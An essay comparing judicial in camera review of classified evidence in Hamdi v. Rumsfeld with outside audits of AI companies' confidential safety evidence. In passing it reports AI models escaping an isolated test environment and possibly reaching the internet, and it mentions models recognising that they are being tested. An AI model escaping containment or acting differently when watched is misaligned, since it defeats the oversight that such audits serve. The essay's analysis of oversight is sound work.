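# Judicial in camera review of classified evidence as a model for auditing confidential AI safety evidence

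## Secret evidence in court and confidential evidence at AI companies

In camera review is a judge's private reading of evidence. Courts use it when a dispute depends on a document that its owner has good reason to keep secret. The judge reads the document and rules without making it public. AI companies have recently started to do something similar by letting outside auditors read confidential test results and internal records. The auditors then publish conclusions about how dangerous the companies' models are. In both cases, everyone else has to rely on the judge's or auditors' conclusions without being able to check the evidence.

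*Hamdi v. Rumsfeld*, which went through the American federal courts between 2002 and 2004, is a good case for examining in camera review in detail, because the parties disputed nearly every part of it. The US military was holding an American citizen, Yaser Hamdi, as an enemy combatant. A trial judge ordered the government to produce the secret papers supporting that designation, and an appeals court overturned the order.

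### The legal terms

In camera is Latin for "in chambers", according to the U.S. Courts' *Glossary of Legal Terms*, and chambers are a judge's offices. Suppose a woman sues the firm that fired her and asks for a memo that her manager wrote the week before. The firm answers that the memo contains its lawyers' advice, which it doesn't have to share. The two sides can't settle this by argument alone because only the firm has read the memo. So the judge reads it alone and either orders the firm to hand it over or gives it back. If the firm gets it back, the woman never learns what was in it.

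Here the judge reads the memo only to decide whether the other side may have it. A judge can also read secret papers to decide the case itself, which is a much bigger step to take in private. The judge in Hamdi wanted to do this by checking the military's label against its own records. An AI audit is more like this second use, because the auditor reads a company's files to check whether its claims are true.

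Ex parte means that only one side is present or informed, so the other side cannot answer. People confuse this with in camera review, which excludes the public rather than the opponent. A judge can close a courtroom to the press and still have both sides' lawyers in it. Police normally request search warrants ex parte because a suspect with advance notice would remove the evidence. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld*, Doumar (2002) combined in camera and ex parte review in an order calling for the military's documents "solely for in camera review, ex parte". Hamdi's lawyers knew about the demand and had argued at the hearing before it, but they would never have read the documents.

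Courts seal records and proceedings to keep them confidential. In *Sealing Court Records and Proceedings*, a guide for federal judges, Reagan (2010) describes clerks storing sealed papers apart from the public file, in a secure room or vault. Courts have added electronic safeguards as files have moved onto computers. Instead of sealing a whole document, a court can often redact it, removing certain passages before others may read the rest.

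A declaration is a signed written statement offered as evidence. In national-security cases, an official often uses one to summarise files that the court has not seen, and the court must decide how much weight to give the summary. The declaration in Hamdi was two pages long. AI companies do something similar when they publish general descriptions of tests that no outsider watched. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that such public information rarely lets a reader work out the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

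Finally, habeas corpus ("you have the body") is a court procedure that makes the government justify holding a prisoner. Hamdi's father used it on his son's behalf. It matters for the comparison because, once the procedure is under way, it is the government that must give reasons, and a judge can ask what those reasons are based on.

### Secrecy as the exception and as the rule

American courts are open to the public by default. Reagan gives the usual reasons, which are that public proceedings make judges accountable, build confidence and let people know the legal consequences of their actions. The public's qualified right to see court records comes partly from the common law and partly from the First Amendment. Where the First Amendment applies, a court needs a compelling reason to seal something and must seal no more than that reason requires. Under the common law, a court weighs the need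 for secrecy against a strong presumption of access.

Under these rules, papers that the two sides exchange while preparing for trial are private. If a party then files them with a motion that could decide the case, and so asks the court to base a decision on them, the public gains a qualified right to see them.

An AI company's internal records, by contrast, are private unless the company chooses to share them or a law requires it to, even when a decision affecting millions of people rests on them. Secret evidence is also much more routine at AI companies than in court. Reagan (2013) observes in *Keeping Government Secrets* that most courts rarely if ever encounter classified information, whereas an AI auditor with inside access works with confidential material every day.

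### What AI companies keep to themselves

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Examples include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an outside assessment by a nonprofit that evaluates such models. Frontier developers make dangerous-capability claims, statements that a model can or cannot do something that could cause severe harm, such as help build a biological weapon. An auditor, which companies often call an "evaluator", is an outside person or body that checks these claims against confidential evidence. Brundage and colleagues call the whole practice "frontier AI auditing", which for them also includes checking the company's conduct against relevant standards.

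The confidential material, or safety evidence, comes in several forms. Test transcripts record what a model wrote and did during a test. A long, dull transcript can contain one important line. IT Brief New Zealand reported that Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found transcripts suggesting that models might have reached the internet. Training records show how the company made the model, and compute records show how much processing power it used and for what. Security findings describe weaknesses in software or in the company's own defences, and incident logs record what happened when something went wrong. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors see governance records and interview staff, since a company can have an accurate test result and still handle it badly.

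Sometimes even the existence of a model is secret. METR (2026) says it sorts the information developers show it into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers working directly on an unreleased model may know its capabilities, the test schedule and which company built it, and they refer to the model by an animal codename even among themselves. METR also warns its staff against confirming that they do *not* have access to something, because a listener who collects enough denials can work out what they do have access to. An auditor who accepts access on these terms has to safeguard the evidence, much as a court clerk does, as well as evaluate it, as a judge does.

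### Reasons for keeping it secret

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety: some of the information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information".

The worry about malicious actors seems justified for at least some of the evidence, because the most convincing evidence can also be the most dangerous to publish. IT Brief New Zealand reported that Anthropic had begun the review of its transcripts after OpenAI disclosed that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. A complete log of such an escape would be excellent evidence of what the models can do, but until the vulnerability was fixed, it would also show readers how to exploit it. Similarly, a transcript that conclusively proves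 a model can help with a biological weapon is likely to contain that help.

Military secrecy has a similar logic. Reagan defines classified information as information that an intelligence agency has determined could damage national security if it reached the wrong person. In Hamdi, the government said that its criteria for distinguishing combatants from other captives were classified, probably because a fighter who knew them would know what to deny. A judge may also need interrogation records and the names of sources to determine whether the military has the right man, but an enemy could use that information too.

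Commercial sensitivity is harder to weigh. A rival who learns how a company trained its best model can catch up sooner and more cheaply. Anthropic gave a version of this reason for the redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), describing them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If a faster race makes everyone less safe, such a redaction protects the public. It also protects the company's lead, and an outsider who sees only the redacted text can't tell how much it serves each purpose. The military evidence in Hamdi involved no market rival, but courts also handle commercial secrets, and Reagan lists trade secrets alongside classified information among the things courts properly keep confidential.

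In both settings, the body that holds the evidence also decides, at least at first, what counts as secret. American law places some checks on the government's decision. Under the state secrets privilege, which lets the government resist disclosure in civil lawsuits, the head of the department concerned must consider the matter personally, and the government must show a reasonable danger to national security. The court then evaluates the claim for itself, as the Congressional Research Service's *The State Secrets Privilege* (2011) explains, and may read the material in camera to do so. Hamdi was not decided on this privilege, but the privilege shows that someone other than the holder of the evidence can test a claim of secrecy. With AI companies, much depends on the contract between the developer and the auditor, and Brundage and colleagues report that the public rarely sees the terms.

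The two kinds of secrecy have begun to overlap in one area. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs federal agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. Some evidence about AI will then be legally classified, regardless of what the developer prefers.

None of this justifies withholding everything. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside investigators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can. She accepts that some evidence will be redacted to protect intellectual property, and that readers will have to trust investigators not to lie. But she objects to asking readers to trust the investigators' judgement on unsettled scientific questions as well. Her argument also weakens the commercial reason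 for secrecy. Competitors learn about each other's safety methods mainly from what they publish, she writes, so a company that hides its methods may keep rivals from adopting safety practices it would want them to use.

Brundage and colleagues put more weight on confidentiality. In their view, many of the details are legitimately secret and need an expert to interpret them, so publication alone cannot produce well-founded trust. They propose giving the public a summary or a redacted report, and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. Both sides would allow redactions and bring outsiders into the company, so their positions are closer than they look. It would be sensible to ask for a reason for withholding each item. The danger from attackers justifies withholding a working method of breaking into a computer network, but not the fact that the testers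 ran out of time.

### Who does what

The roles in the two settings line up as follows.

| | Hamdi | AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the claim | The military | The developer |
| Who holds the evidence | The military | The developer |
| Who reads it | The judge | The auditor |
| Who bears the risk of error | The detainee and the public | The public |
| What decision follows | Detention or release | Release or restriction of a model |

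The problem comes from the top two rows, because whoever makes the claim also controls the means of checking it. The row on the risk of error doesn't show that trusting the holder of the evidence favours confinement in the court case and release in the AI case. The military claimed that Hamdi was dangerous, so a reviewer who wrongly believed it would have left him in prison. A developer that wants to release a model usually claims that the model is safe enough, so a reviewer who wrongly believes it helps release a dangerous product.

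The people at risk differ as well. Hamdi was one identifiable man, with a father to file a petition and lawyers to argue it. The public that lives with an AI company's mistakes has nobody in particular to speak for it, and Brundage and colleagues describe it as having little ability to scrutinise or contest the outcome. (A mistake in the other direction, which keeps a harmless model off the market, costs mainly the developer and its customers.)

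The comparison is analytical, since AI auditors do not work under rules of court. Brundage and colleagues draw their precedents from financial auditors, product-testing laboratories and the security specialists whom companies hire to break into their own systems. Those are good precedents when the client wants the check done. Courts have more experience with parties who would rather not disclose their secrets, so Hamdi is worth discussing.

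The arrangement has seven parts, each of which can succeed or fail separately. Someone has to demand the evidence, which is where the trouble began in Hamdi. The reviewer has to decide how far to accept the holder's judgement without fully re-examining it. If only one side sees the file, errors may go unchallenged, so some legal systems use a security-cleared advocate, who may see secret evidence and argue against the side that holds it. An auditor needs access to more than the evidence the company selects, and the public needs a published result that is still informative after redaction. AI evidence also needs a technical check, because test results depend on elicitation (the effort made to bring out the most a model can do) and evaluation awareness (the model's ability to recognise that it is being tested). Finally, someone must have the power to act if the review finds a problem.

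## The demand for sealed documents in Hamdi

### From Afghanistan to a Norfolk brig

Yaser Hamdi was born in Louisiana in 1980, which made him an American citizen, and moved to Saudi Arabia with his family as a child. By 2001 he was in Afghanistan, and his father and the government disagreed about why. His father said Hamdi had gone there to do relief work less than two months before the attacks of 11 September, too recently to have had military training. As the Supreme Court later summarised the father's account, Hamdi was 20, was travelling on his own for the first time, and could not get out once the war began.

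The *Declaration of Michael H. Mobbs* (2002), a sworn statement by a Defense Department adviser, gives the military's account. Mobbs wrote that Hamdi became affiliated with a unit of the Taliban, who then ruled Afghanistan, received weapons training, and stayed with the unit after the United States went to war in October 2001. Late that year the unit surrendered to the Northern Alliance, a coalition of Afghan groups fighting the Taliban. Northern Alliance soldiers took Hamdi's Kalashnikov and imprisoned him at Mazar-e-Sharif, then moved him to a prison at Sheberghan after an uprising. An American team interrogated him there. US forces took custody of him, and by early 2002 he was at the naval base at Guantanamo Bay, Cuba.

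Hamdi had told the interrogators at Sheberghan that he was born in the United States. According to *Brief for the Respondents*, the government's 2004 Supreme Court filing by Olson, Clement and colleagues, the military obtained records of his birth while he was at Guantanamo. It moved him in April 2002 to the brig, or military jail, at the naval station in Norfolk, Virginia. So the military checked at least one of Hamdi's statements against an independent record and found it true. Nobody outside the government could check the rest of his reported statements this way.

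The military kept Hamdi in solitary confinement in Norfolk, without charge or a lawyer. The government argued that the military could do this because he was an enemy combatant, which The Herald Journal (2002) called "a somewhat elastic term" for a kind of wartime prisoner.

A prisoner who can't communicate with anyone can't ask a court for help, so the law lets a "next friend" file a petition for him. Frank Dunham, the federal public defender for the district, tried this in May 2002, and so did a private citizen from New Jersey. The appeals court dismissed both petitions because neither man had a significant relationship with Hamdi. Hamdi's father, Esam Fouad Hamdi, had such a relationship, and he filed a habeas corpus petition on 11 June. It went to Robert Doumar, a trial judge appointed by Ronald Reagan.

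Doumar appointed the public defender's office as Hamdi's counsel that same day and ordered the military to let a lawyer see him within 72 hours. The appeals court blocked the visit and then, on 12 July, reversed the order. Hamdi did not meet his lawyers until February 2004, so both accounts of his time in Afghanistan reached the judge second-hand. His father had not been in contact with him since the Americans took custody, and Mobbs worked from files.

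### Two pages of evidence

The government filed the Mobbs declaration, which has nine numbered paragraphs, on 25 July 2002, along with a motion to dismiss the petition. When the Supreme Court ruled almost two years later, the declaration was still the only evidence the government had given any court to justify the detention.

Mobbs began by writing that he was a special adviser to the under secretary of defense for policy, that he headed a group on detainee policy, and that he had reviewed "relevant records and reports". Three paragraphs then describe Hamdi's journey, surrender and interrogation, and three more describe how the military classified him. In the last paragraph, Mobbs wrote that a later interview had confirmed that Hamdi surrendered and gave up his gun.

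Mobbs said his work on detainees began in mid-February 2002. Every screening he described had taken place by January, so he was presumably relying on other people's records for all of them. He swore to their contents under penalty of perjury, "to the best of my knowledge, information and belief". That oath is good evidence that Mobbs honestly reported what he had read, but much weaker evidence that the soldiers and interrogators who wrote the records were accurate.

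Mobbs argued that Hamdi was an enemy combatant because he was associated with the Taliban, who were at war with the United States. This argument depends heavily on the word "associated", which Mobbs did not define. By 2004 the government's lawyers, Olson and colleagues, were using a narrower definition, in which an enemy combatant was someone who was part of hostile forces, or supported them, *and* who took part in armed conflict against the United States. A man who trained with a Taliban unit but never fought might meet the first definition but not the second. The declaration does not show which of the two was closer to the military's secret criteria in 2001.

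### The first order and the hearing

Doumar first demanded the underlying documents on 31 July. He gave the government until noon on 6 August to produce them, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Yaser Esam Hamdi v. Rumsfeld*, an online collection of papers from the case. On 5 August the government asked to be excused. On 8 August the appeals court told Doumar to decide first whether the declaration was sufficient by itself, and he held a hearing on that question on 13 August.

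Doumar said he would pick the declaration apart "piece by piece", and he asked whether it contained any claim that Hamdi had ever fired a weapon. He also asked what authority Mobbs had and what part he had played in classifying Hamdi. The government's lawyer, Gregory Garre, could not explain.

Some of Judge Doumar's scepticism was misplaced. Dorf (2002), in *Who Decides Whether Yaser Hamdi, or Any Other Citizen, Is an Enemy*, agreed with him that the declaration was inadequate, but noted that he seemed to find the name "Mobbs" suspicious in itself. Doumar had also suggested that the government's theory would allow it to dunk enemy combatants in boiling oil.

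Doumar also said at the hearing that he had no doubt Hamdi had carried a gun and had gone to Afghanistan to be with the Taliban. The government later quoted this against him. The point is fair, since a judge who already believes the main allegations may not seem to need the files. But Doumar didn't know the military's test for an enemy combatant, so he couldn't tell whether a man who had done those things would meet it. In his order three days later, he wrote that the government might well be right about Hamdi, but that he could not find so on the facts he had.

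### The order of 16 August

In that order, Doumar accepted that courts owe the military deference when it designates someone an enemy combatant. He also held that a citizen in Hamdi's position was entitled to "meaningful judicial review", which had to settle at least four questions:

1. Did someone with the proper authority decide Hamdi's status?
2. Were the screening criteria, and the way the military used them, fair enough to satisfy the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take away a person's liberty without due process of law?
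3. On what basis had the government decided that holding him without charge or a lawyer served national security?
4. Did the Geneva Convention on prisoners of war, or the military's own regulations, require a different process?

He then went through the declaration paragraph by paragraph. Mobbs had not explained what authority a special adviser has over such decisions, or who had asked him to review the files. He had written that Hamdi "affiliated with a Taliban military unit" without saying what affiliation meant or how much of it made someone a combatant. He had not named the unit or its commander, or said where Hamdi had trained or whether the unit had fought while Hamdi was with it.

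The most damaging statements in the declaration were Hamdi's own, as paraphrased by Mobbs. Mobbs reported that Hamdi had come to Afghanistan to train with the Taliban and, "if necessary", to fight for them. Judge Doumar asked what would have made it necessary. Hamdi might have meant that he would fight in self-defence or if the Taliban forced him, and either would be a different admission from a promise to fight whenever the unit needed him. The judge wanted complete copies of the statements because such remarks are so easily taken out of context.

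The screening criteria came up repeatedly. Mobbs wrote that a team at Sheberghan had found that Hamdi met "the criteria", and that another team had later found that he met criteria for transfer to Guantanamo. Mobbs did not list either set of criteria, and Doumar could not tell whether they were the same. If they were different, the second screening would not have confirmed the first team's finding.

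The government's legal argument also went beyond its evidence. In their brief, the government's lawyers constantly called Hamdi an "illegal" enemy combatant, a term Mobbs never used. They also wrote at length about gathering intelligence from him, which Mobbs did not mention. Mobbs gave no reason for the solitary confinement either.

Some of these faults are more serious than others. Doumar complained that Mobbs might not be a paid government employee, although Mobbs had written that he headed a Defense Department policy group. Doumar also asked whether American or Northern Alliance forces had first classified Hamdi, although the next paragraph of the declaration refers to an American screening team. The missing description of Hamdi's clothing would probably not have decided anything. The complaints about the criteria and the paraphrases are much stronger, because a reader trying to reach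 an independent view would most need to know the test and what Hamdi actually said.

### What the judge asked to see

Doumar wanted Hamdi's statements and the interview notes, so far as they concerned why Hamdi went to Afghanistan, what he did there and any part he played in the Taliban's forces. He asked for the names and addresses of the interrogators, the dates of the interviews, any Northern Alliance statements about the surrender, and a list of the dates and places of Hamdi's capture and detention. He also wanted to know which official had decided that Hamdi was an illegal enemy combatant and which had decided to move him to Norfolk. On 16 August he added the screening criteria to his demand.

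The government had until 4:30 p.m. on 21 August to deliver all this under seal. Doumar would read it in camera and ex parte, and the government could redact "intelligence matters" that had no bearing on Hamdi's legal status. The rest of the case stayed open. A few days earlier, Doumar had ordered both sides to supply an extra copy of every unsealed filing for the press and the public.

Much of the material should already have existed because, as Doumar pointed out, military regulations required a record of a prisoner's date and place of capture, the unit that captured him and the circumstances. Hamdi's lawyers also told the court that some of his statements were unclassified, and that the government had already given them to the lawyers for John Walker Lindh, another American captured in Afghanistan. If they were right, the government was refusing to show a judge, in private, papers that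 it had shown to a defendant's lawyers in another case.

According to the order's first footnote, the government had suggested in its filing of 25 July that it could submit a copy of the classified screening criteria to Doumar ex parte and under seal. At the hearing on 13 August, however, it said that it was no longer willing to produce anything more.

The earlier offer suggests that the government thought a judge could read the criteria without endangering anyone, and it is hard to see what could have made them more dangerous in the next 19 days. Legal strategy is a likelier explanation. On 8 August the appeals court had told Doumar to consider the declaration by itself, and handing over more evidence would have undercut the argument that he didn't need more. Lawyers can legitimately argue this, but the argument is about what the judge was entitled to ask for and doesn't depend on the documents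 being secret.

In *Courtroom Tips For The War On Terror*, a CBS News commentary on the hearing, Cohen argued that the refusal was unnecessary because the government could have shared the details in camera and under seal without jeopardising any secrets. He also thought it unwise because the government's attitude would make other judges suspicious in later terrorism cases.

The government never complied with the order. Doumar extended the deadline to 26 August, then suspended it during the appeal, and the appeals court reversed him in January 2003. After the Supreme Court set that ruling aside, he did read secret files about Hamdi. Clearinghouse lists a filing of classified documents under seal on 8 October 2004, which Doumar read and returned to security officers at the Justice Department. Hamdi arrived in Saudi Arabia three days later under a settlement, and Doumar dismissed the petition.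 The 2004 review makes it harder to argue that sealed review was unworkable, but it was a smaller demand than the one in 2002 because it covered only the documents on which the government planned to rely.

### Why a summary cannot verify itself

The main problem with the declaration, as Dorf pointed out, was that it summarised the government's case and left out most of the evidence behind its conclusions. A judge who has only a summary can check whether it is consistent and plausible, but it can be both and still be wrong, because its author chose which facts to include and how to reword and label them. To check those choices, the judge needs to see the evidence being summarised.

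This applies even when the author is honest. Mobbs may have believed everything he wrote, and it may have been true, but a careful summary of bad records can look exactly like a careful summary of good ones. A longer declaration would have helped a little by giving Doumar more claims to compare with each other, but the government would still have chosen all of them.

Dorf also gave a legal argument for letting the judge see the record. He relied on the "jurisdictional fact" doctrine, which he traced to the Supreme Court's 1932 decision in *Crowell v. Benson*. Under that doctrine, a court may examine for itself a fact on which an executive body's power over a case depends. The military could hold Hamdi outside the ordinary criminal courts only if he was an enemy combatant. If the military had the final say on whether he was one, it would also decide the limits of its own power. The government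 relied heavily on *Ex parte Quirin*, a wartime case about Nazi saboteurs, but Dorf noted that the justices had reviewed much of the factual record from the saboteurs' military trial.

AI companies can end up in a similar position. Suppose a company promises stronger safeguards for any model that crosses a danger threshold. If the company then finds that a new model falls below the threshold, it has also found that its promise doesn't apply. That is a good reason to have someone else check this finding, even if the company is trusted to make most other decisions alone.

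Secrecy is a reason to limit who reads the evidence, but not to exclude every outside reader. If the worry is that an enemy will see an interrogator's name, having a judge read the file in a locked room removes most of that risk. Some risk remains because any additional reader could leak or lose something, and an outside reader needs a secure way to handle the material. But a holder who refuses even a reader it trusts needs another reason, such as the burden of collecting the files or the reader's lack of expertise. The government made arguments of that kind, and they did better on appeal than secrecy alone would have.

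### A hypothetical audit

In a hypothetical case, a developer publishes a two-page statement about a new model, written by an adviser in its policy department. The adviser writes that she has reviewed the relevant tests and that the model gave only "limited assistance" with biological tasks. She adds that a review team found that the model fell below the company's biological-weapons threshold, and that a later test confirmed this. The company won't publish the transcripts because readers might learn something dangerous from them.

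An auditor could adapt Doumar's list almost line by line.

| What Doumar demanded | What the auditor would request |
|---|---|
| Hamdi's statements and the interview notes | Complete transcripts of the tests, with the graders' notes |
| The interrogators' names and the interview dates | The names of the testers and the test dates |
| Northern Alliance statements about the surrender | Reports from outside biologists who took part |
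| The dates and places of capture and detention | A log of which version of the model was tested, and when |
| The official who classified Hamdi | The person who decided that the model was below the threshold |
| The official who moved him to Norfolk | The person who approved the release |
| The screening criteria | The written definition of the threshold, with every revision |

The auditor starts by asking who made the decision and with what authority. The auditor learns that the adviser read a set of slides, and that the decision belonged to the head of safety, who signed it before the last tests had finished. The finding could still be correct, but the auditor knows whose notes to read and which results that person hadn't seen. If the head of safety had signed after reading the full results, the adviser's job title would hardly matter.

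Under the criteria in the company's policy, a model crosses the threshold if it completes at least half of a set of 50 tasks. This model completed 26, or 52 per cent. The review team then threw out four tasks as badly written, and the model had passed all four. That left 22 out of 46, or 48 per cent, which put the model below the threshold. The four tasks may have been bad, since test questions often are. The auditor would want to know whether anyone had complained about them before the score came in, and whether the team looked just as hard for bad tasks among the ones the model failed.

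The transcripts show what "limited assistance" meant. Of the 24 tasks that the company counted as failures, the model got 9 wrong and refused to attempt the other 15. A refusal is useful evidence about the model's safeguards, but it doesn't show that the model lacked the knowledge, and someone might later find a way round it. If the model had completed just one of those 15 tasks, it would have scored 23 out of 46, exactly half, and crossed the threshold. Finding out whether it could have done so would take more testing, but without the transcripts the auditor wouldn't know that the testing was needed. The transcripts might also show that the "later test" used an older version of the model, in which case that test confirmed very little.

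Finally, the auditor asks whether the company's own policy required another process. The policy requires a panel of outside biologists to review any case where the result is in doubt. No panel met. The company explains that there was no doubt, because the review team had already decided that the model was below the threshold.

The government made a similar argument about Hamdi. The Geneva Convention calls for a tribunal when there is doubt about a captive's status. Olson and colleagues replied that Hamdi's status was not in doubt because the President had already determined that Taliban detainees did not qualify as prisoners of war. In both cases, the body that made the decision also decides whether it is doubtful enough to need checking. The auditor can at least ask the review team to explain in writing why there was no room for doubt when the score was two points below the limit after four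 tasks the model had passed were removed.

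## Why the appeals court deferred, and whether companies deserve the same

The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, ruled against Doumar in July 2002 and again in January 2003. In July it told Doumar to slow down, but rejected the government's claim that he had no authority to review the military's decision at all. In January it held that two pages from the military were enough.

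The July ruling concerned Doumar's order to let a lawyer see Hamdi alone. Doumar had set the visit for three days before the government's answer was due. The appeals judges found little sign that he had considered how the visit might affect interrogations, or how far a court may review the military's view of who is a combatant. They told him to consider "the most cautious procedures first", because these might settle the case and make more intrusive ones unnecessary.

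The government had asked the judges to go much further and dismiss the petition outright, on the ground that courts may not second-guess the military about enemy combatants. The judges refused, writing that dismissal would let the government indefinitely hold any citizen it called an enemy combatant, without charges or a lawyer, on its "say-so".

The government also tried to give the appeals judges a sealed declaration, ex parte, that explained how the military screened captives and why Hamdi met the criteria. The judges replied that factual evidence should go to the trial judge first. So at this stage the government itself was proposing a secret reading. It made a similar suggestion to Doumar later that month, then changed its mind in August.

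### Four reasons for deference

After Doumar ordered the government to produce its files, he let it appeal on a single question, whether the Mobbs declaration alone allowed "meaningful judicial review". In January 2003, in *Rumsfeld v. Hamdi* (law databases sometimes reverse the names), the same three Fourth Circuit judges held that the declaration was sufficient, cancelled the order for the documents and told Doumar to dismiss the petition. They gave four main reasons.

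The court's most important reason for deferring was that the Constitution gives Congress and the President, but not the courts, specific powers over war. The judges connected this to democracy, reasoning that the branches most accountable to the people should be the ones that ask them for the ultimate sacrifice, and that a court that interfered would infringe the public's right to govern itself.

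The judges also doubted their own competence. To decide whether Hamdi was a combatant, a court would have to establish what he had done before his capture and whether that made him one. The evidence about his activities lay in distant battle zones. Deciding whether they made him a combatant might take fine judgements about what helps an enemy's war effort, which the military makes better than a court does. But military expertise helps much more with classifying an activity than with establishing that it happened. An officer may know better than a judge whether guarding a supply depot counts as fighting. If he has only someone else's report, he is no better placed to know whether a particular prisoner guarded one.

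The court also worried about the burden on the military. Some witnesses might be dead or wounded, and others would have to leave their duties. Asking the Northern Alliance for statements could strain relations with an ally. The judges pictured a search for facts "buried under the rubble of war" and feared it would grow, because Doumar had suggested he might question Hamdi himself.

This reason is convincing for only some of what Doumar wanted. Collecting new statements from Afghan soldiers would have been hard, but he had asked only for copies of any that existed. Listing the dates and places of Hamdi's detention should not have taken anyone away from a battle. The appeals judges also objected that Hamdi's own statements might contain valuable intelligence, but they did not explain how letting one judge read them in private would expose it.

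Finally, the judges relied on Hamdi's capture in a zone of active combat abroad, which they called undisputed. They used this fact to keep the ruling narrow. They said they were not deciding what would happen to a citizen arrested on American soil, and they denied approving a new era of detention by executive order.

The judges then assumed that Mobbs's statements were true and asked whether, "if accurate", they would make the detention lawful. A declaration saying only that Hamdi disliked the United States would presumably have failed this test, but the test cannot catch a false statement. The judges admitted that a capable lawyer could attack the declaration as hearsay (a second-hand account offered as evidence) and probe it for gaps and inconsistencies, but they thought this kind of scepticism belonged in criminal trials. An auditor who used their method would approve a company's summary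 after confirming that a reported score of 48 per cent was below a threshold of 50 per cent, without checking whether the score was correct.

### The fact that nobody disputed

Hamdi's father wrote the petition without having spoken to his son since the Americans took him into custody. The petition said that Hamdi "resided in Afghanistan" when the United States seized him. The appeals judges treated this as placing Hamdi squarely in the combat zone.

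In July 2003 the full Fourth Circuit declined to rehear the case, and several judges wrote opinions. Wilkinson (2003), in *Rumsfeld v. Hamdi*, defended the ruling he had helped write. He pointed out that Hamdi's side had said more than was in the petition. Their filings stated that they were challenging only his imprisonment in Norfolk, not his initial detention in Afghanistan, and his lawyer had agreed in court with Doumar's remark that Hamdi had been "where the fight was". Judge Traxler, who sided with Wilkinson, put the claim more narrowly. He considered it undisputed only that Hamdi had been in Afghanistan during the fighting. Why Hamdi was there and whether he had fought were very much in dispute.

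The judges were right that Hamdi was in Afghanistan during the fighting, since nobody suggested that he had been anywhere else. But a relief worker in Afghanistan in late 2001 would also have been there during the fighting, so his presence does little to show that he was a combatant.

The two sides disagreed about how Hamdi was captured. Traxler quoted a letter in which Hamdi's father told a senator that his son was caught in a local dragnet of non-Afghans in Mazar-e-Sharif. Mobbs wrote that Hamdi gave up his rifle when he surrendered with a Taliban unit after a battle, and that the Northern Alliance then moved the unit from Konduz to a prison in Mazar-e-Sharif. Wilkinson and Traxler both cited the father's letter to support calling the capture undisputed.

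In her dissent in *Rumsfeld v. Hamdi*, Motz made the more basic objection that Hamdi had never had a chance to dispute anything, because the military would not let him come to court or speak to a lawyer. She cited Supreme Court cases from the 1890s which held that a next friend cannot give away the rights of the person he represents. Wilkinson answered that those cases concerned ordinary litigants and did not apply to a battlefield capture. Motz rightly called this "dizzyingly circular", because the court had used the father's words to uphold the label of enemy combatant, and Wilkinson was using that label to explain why the father's words could bind his son.

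Motz agreed that Doumar's order asked for too much. But Mobbs had based his declaration on "relevant records and reports", so the Defense Department must already have collected them. Showing them to a judge, in camera and ex parte if necessary, would not hamper the war. She noted that the government had apparently done something similar in two other terrorism cases.

Wilkinson's reply is the most direct criticism of in camera review in the case. He thought such review "would likely please no one" because the government would have to hand over sensitive material, Hamdi could not contest what the judge read, and the public would not know the real basis for the decision. He also expected arguments over redactions.

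The point about the public is a good one. Under Wilkinson's approach, anyone could read the evidence the court relied on, which was a short public declaration and the parties' own filings. Under Motz's, a judge would have checked the military's claim, but nobody else could have checked the judge's conclusion. AI audits also give up some public scrutiny in exchange for verification. That trade seems worth making when the public evidence is as thin as it was in Hamdi, where people could read two unverified pages and learn why the court ruled as it did, but not whether the pages were true.

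### What the Supreme Court required

On 28 June 2004 the Supreme Court set aside the Fourth Circuit's ruling. No opinion won a majority, but Sandra Day O'Connor wrote a plurality opinion for four of the nine justices. David Souter and Ruth Bader Ginsburg disagreed with part of her reasoning but joined the four in sending the case back, making six votes for that result.

O'Connor first agreed with the government that Congress had authorised the military to hold people who fought for the Taliban in Afghanistan, including American citizens, for as long as that conflict lasted. The remaining question was how the government had to show that Hamdi had fought for the Taliban.

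She rejected the description of Hamdi's capture as "undisputed," writing that living in a country at war is different from being in a combat zone, and that neither is the same as fighting for the enemy. She quoted Judge Luttig, another dissenter in the Fourth Circuit, who had argued that Hamdi could not have conceded anything because nobody had let him speak. But according to Wilkinson, Luttig thought the facts in the declaration were probably enough to justify the detention.

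O'Connor used a balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case about disability benefits, to decide what procedure the government owed Hamdi. A court weighs the affected person's interest against the government's, which includes the burden of a more elaborate procedure. It also considers how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake and how much an extra safeguard would help. A safeguard is therefore worth requiring when it prevents enough harm from mistakes to justify the burden it puts on the government, though O'Connor didn't assign numbers to any of these factors.

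She gave great weight to Hamdi's interest in being free, which she assessed as that of someone detained by mistake. The government also had a weighty interest in keeping fighters away from the war, but she doubted that a basic hearing would do much damage. The military already kept records on the people it detained, and a hearing could stick to what the prisoner had done without examining military strategy. She concluded that the government's procedure left too high a risk of error, while some of what Doumar had ordered would add too little to justify the burden.

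As a fallback, the government asked the courts to apply a "some evidence" standard, under which a judge asks only whether anything in the record could support the military's conclusion, without weighing it against other evidence. The Fourth Circuit had declined to decide whether this was the right test. O'Connor rejected it because courts had mainly used it to review decisions that followed a proper hearing, and Hamdi had never had one. When the government suggested that he could have explained himself during his interrogations, she replied that questioning by a captor hardly counts as fact-finding by a neutral party.

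Justice O'Connor wrote for the plurality that a state of war "is not a blank check for the President". The plurality held that the government must tell a citizen in Hamdi's position which facts it relied on to classify him as an enemy combatant, and must let him answer them before a neutral decision-maker. Hamdi also had the right to a lawyer in the proceedings that followed.

Within those limits, she gave the government considerable leeway. It might use hearsay if nothing more reliable was available. A court could presume that the government's evidence was correct, provided that Hamdi had a fair chance to rebut it. Once the government produced credible evidence, Hamdi might have to produce something more persuasive. She thought this would still protect the "errant tourist, embedded journalist, or local aid worker". An official who knew the records could summarise them, and a properly constituted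 military tribunal might be able to replace the court. These requirements applied only to the decision to keep holding someone, not to the initial capture on the battlefield.

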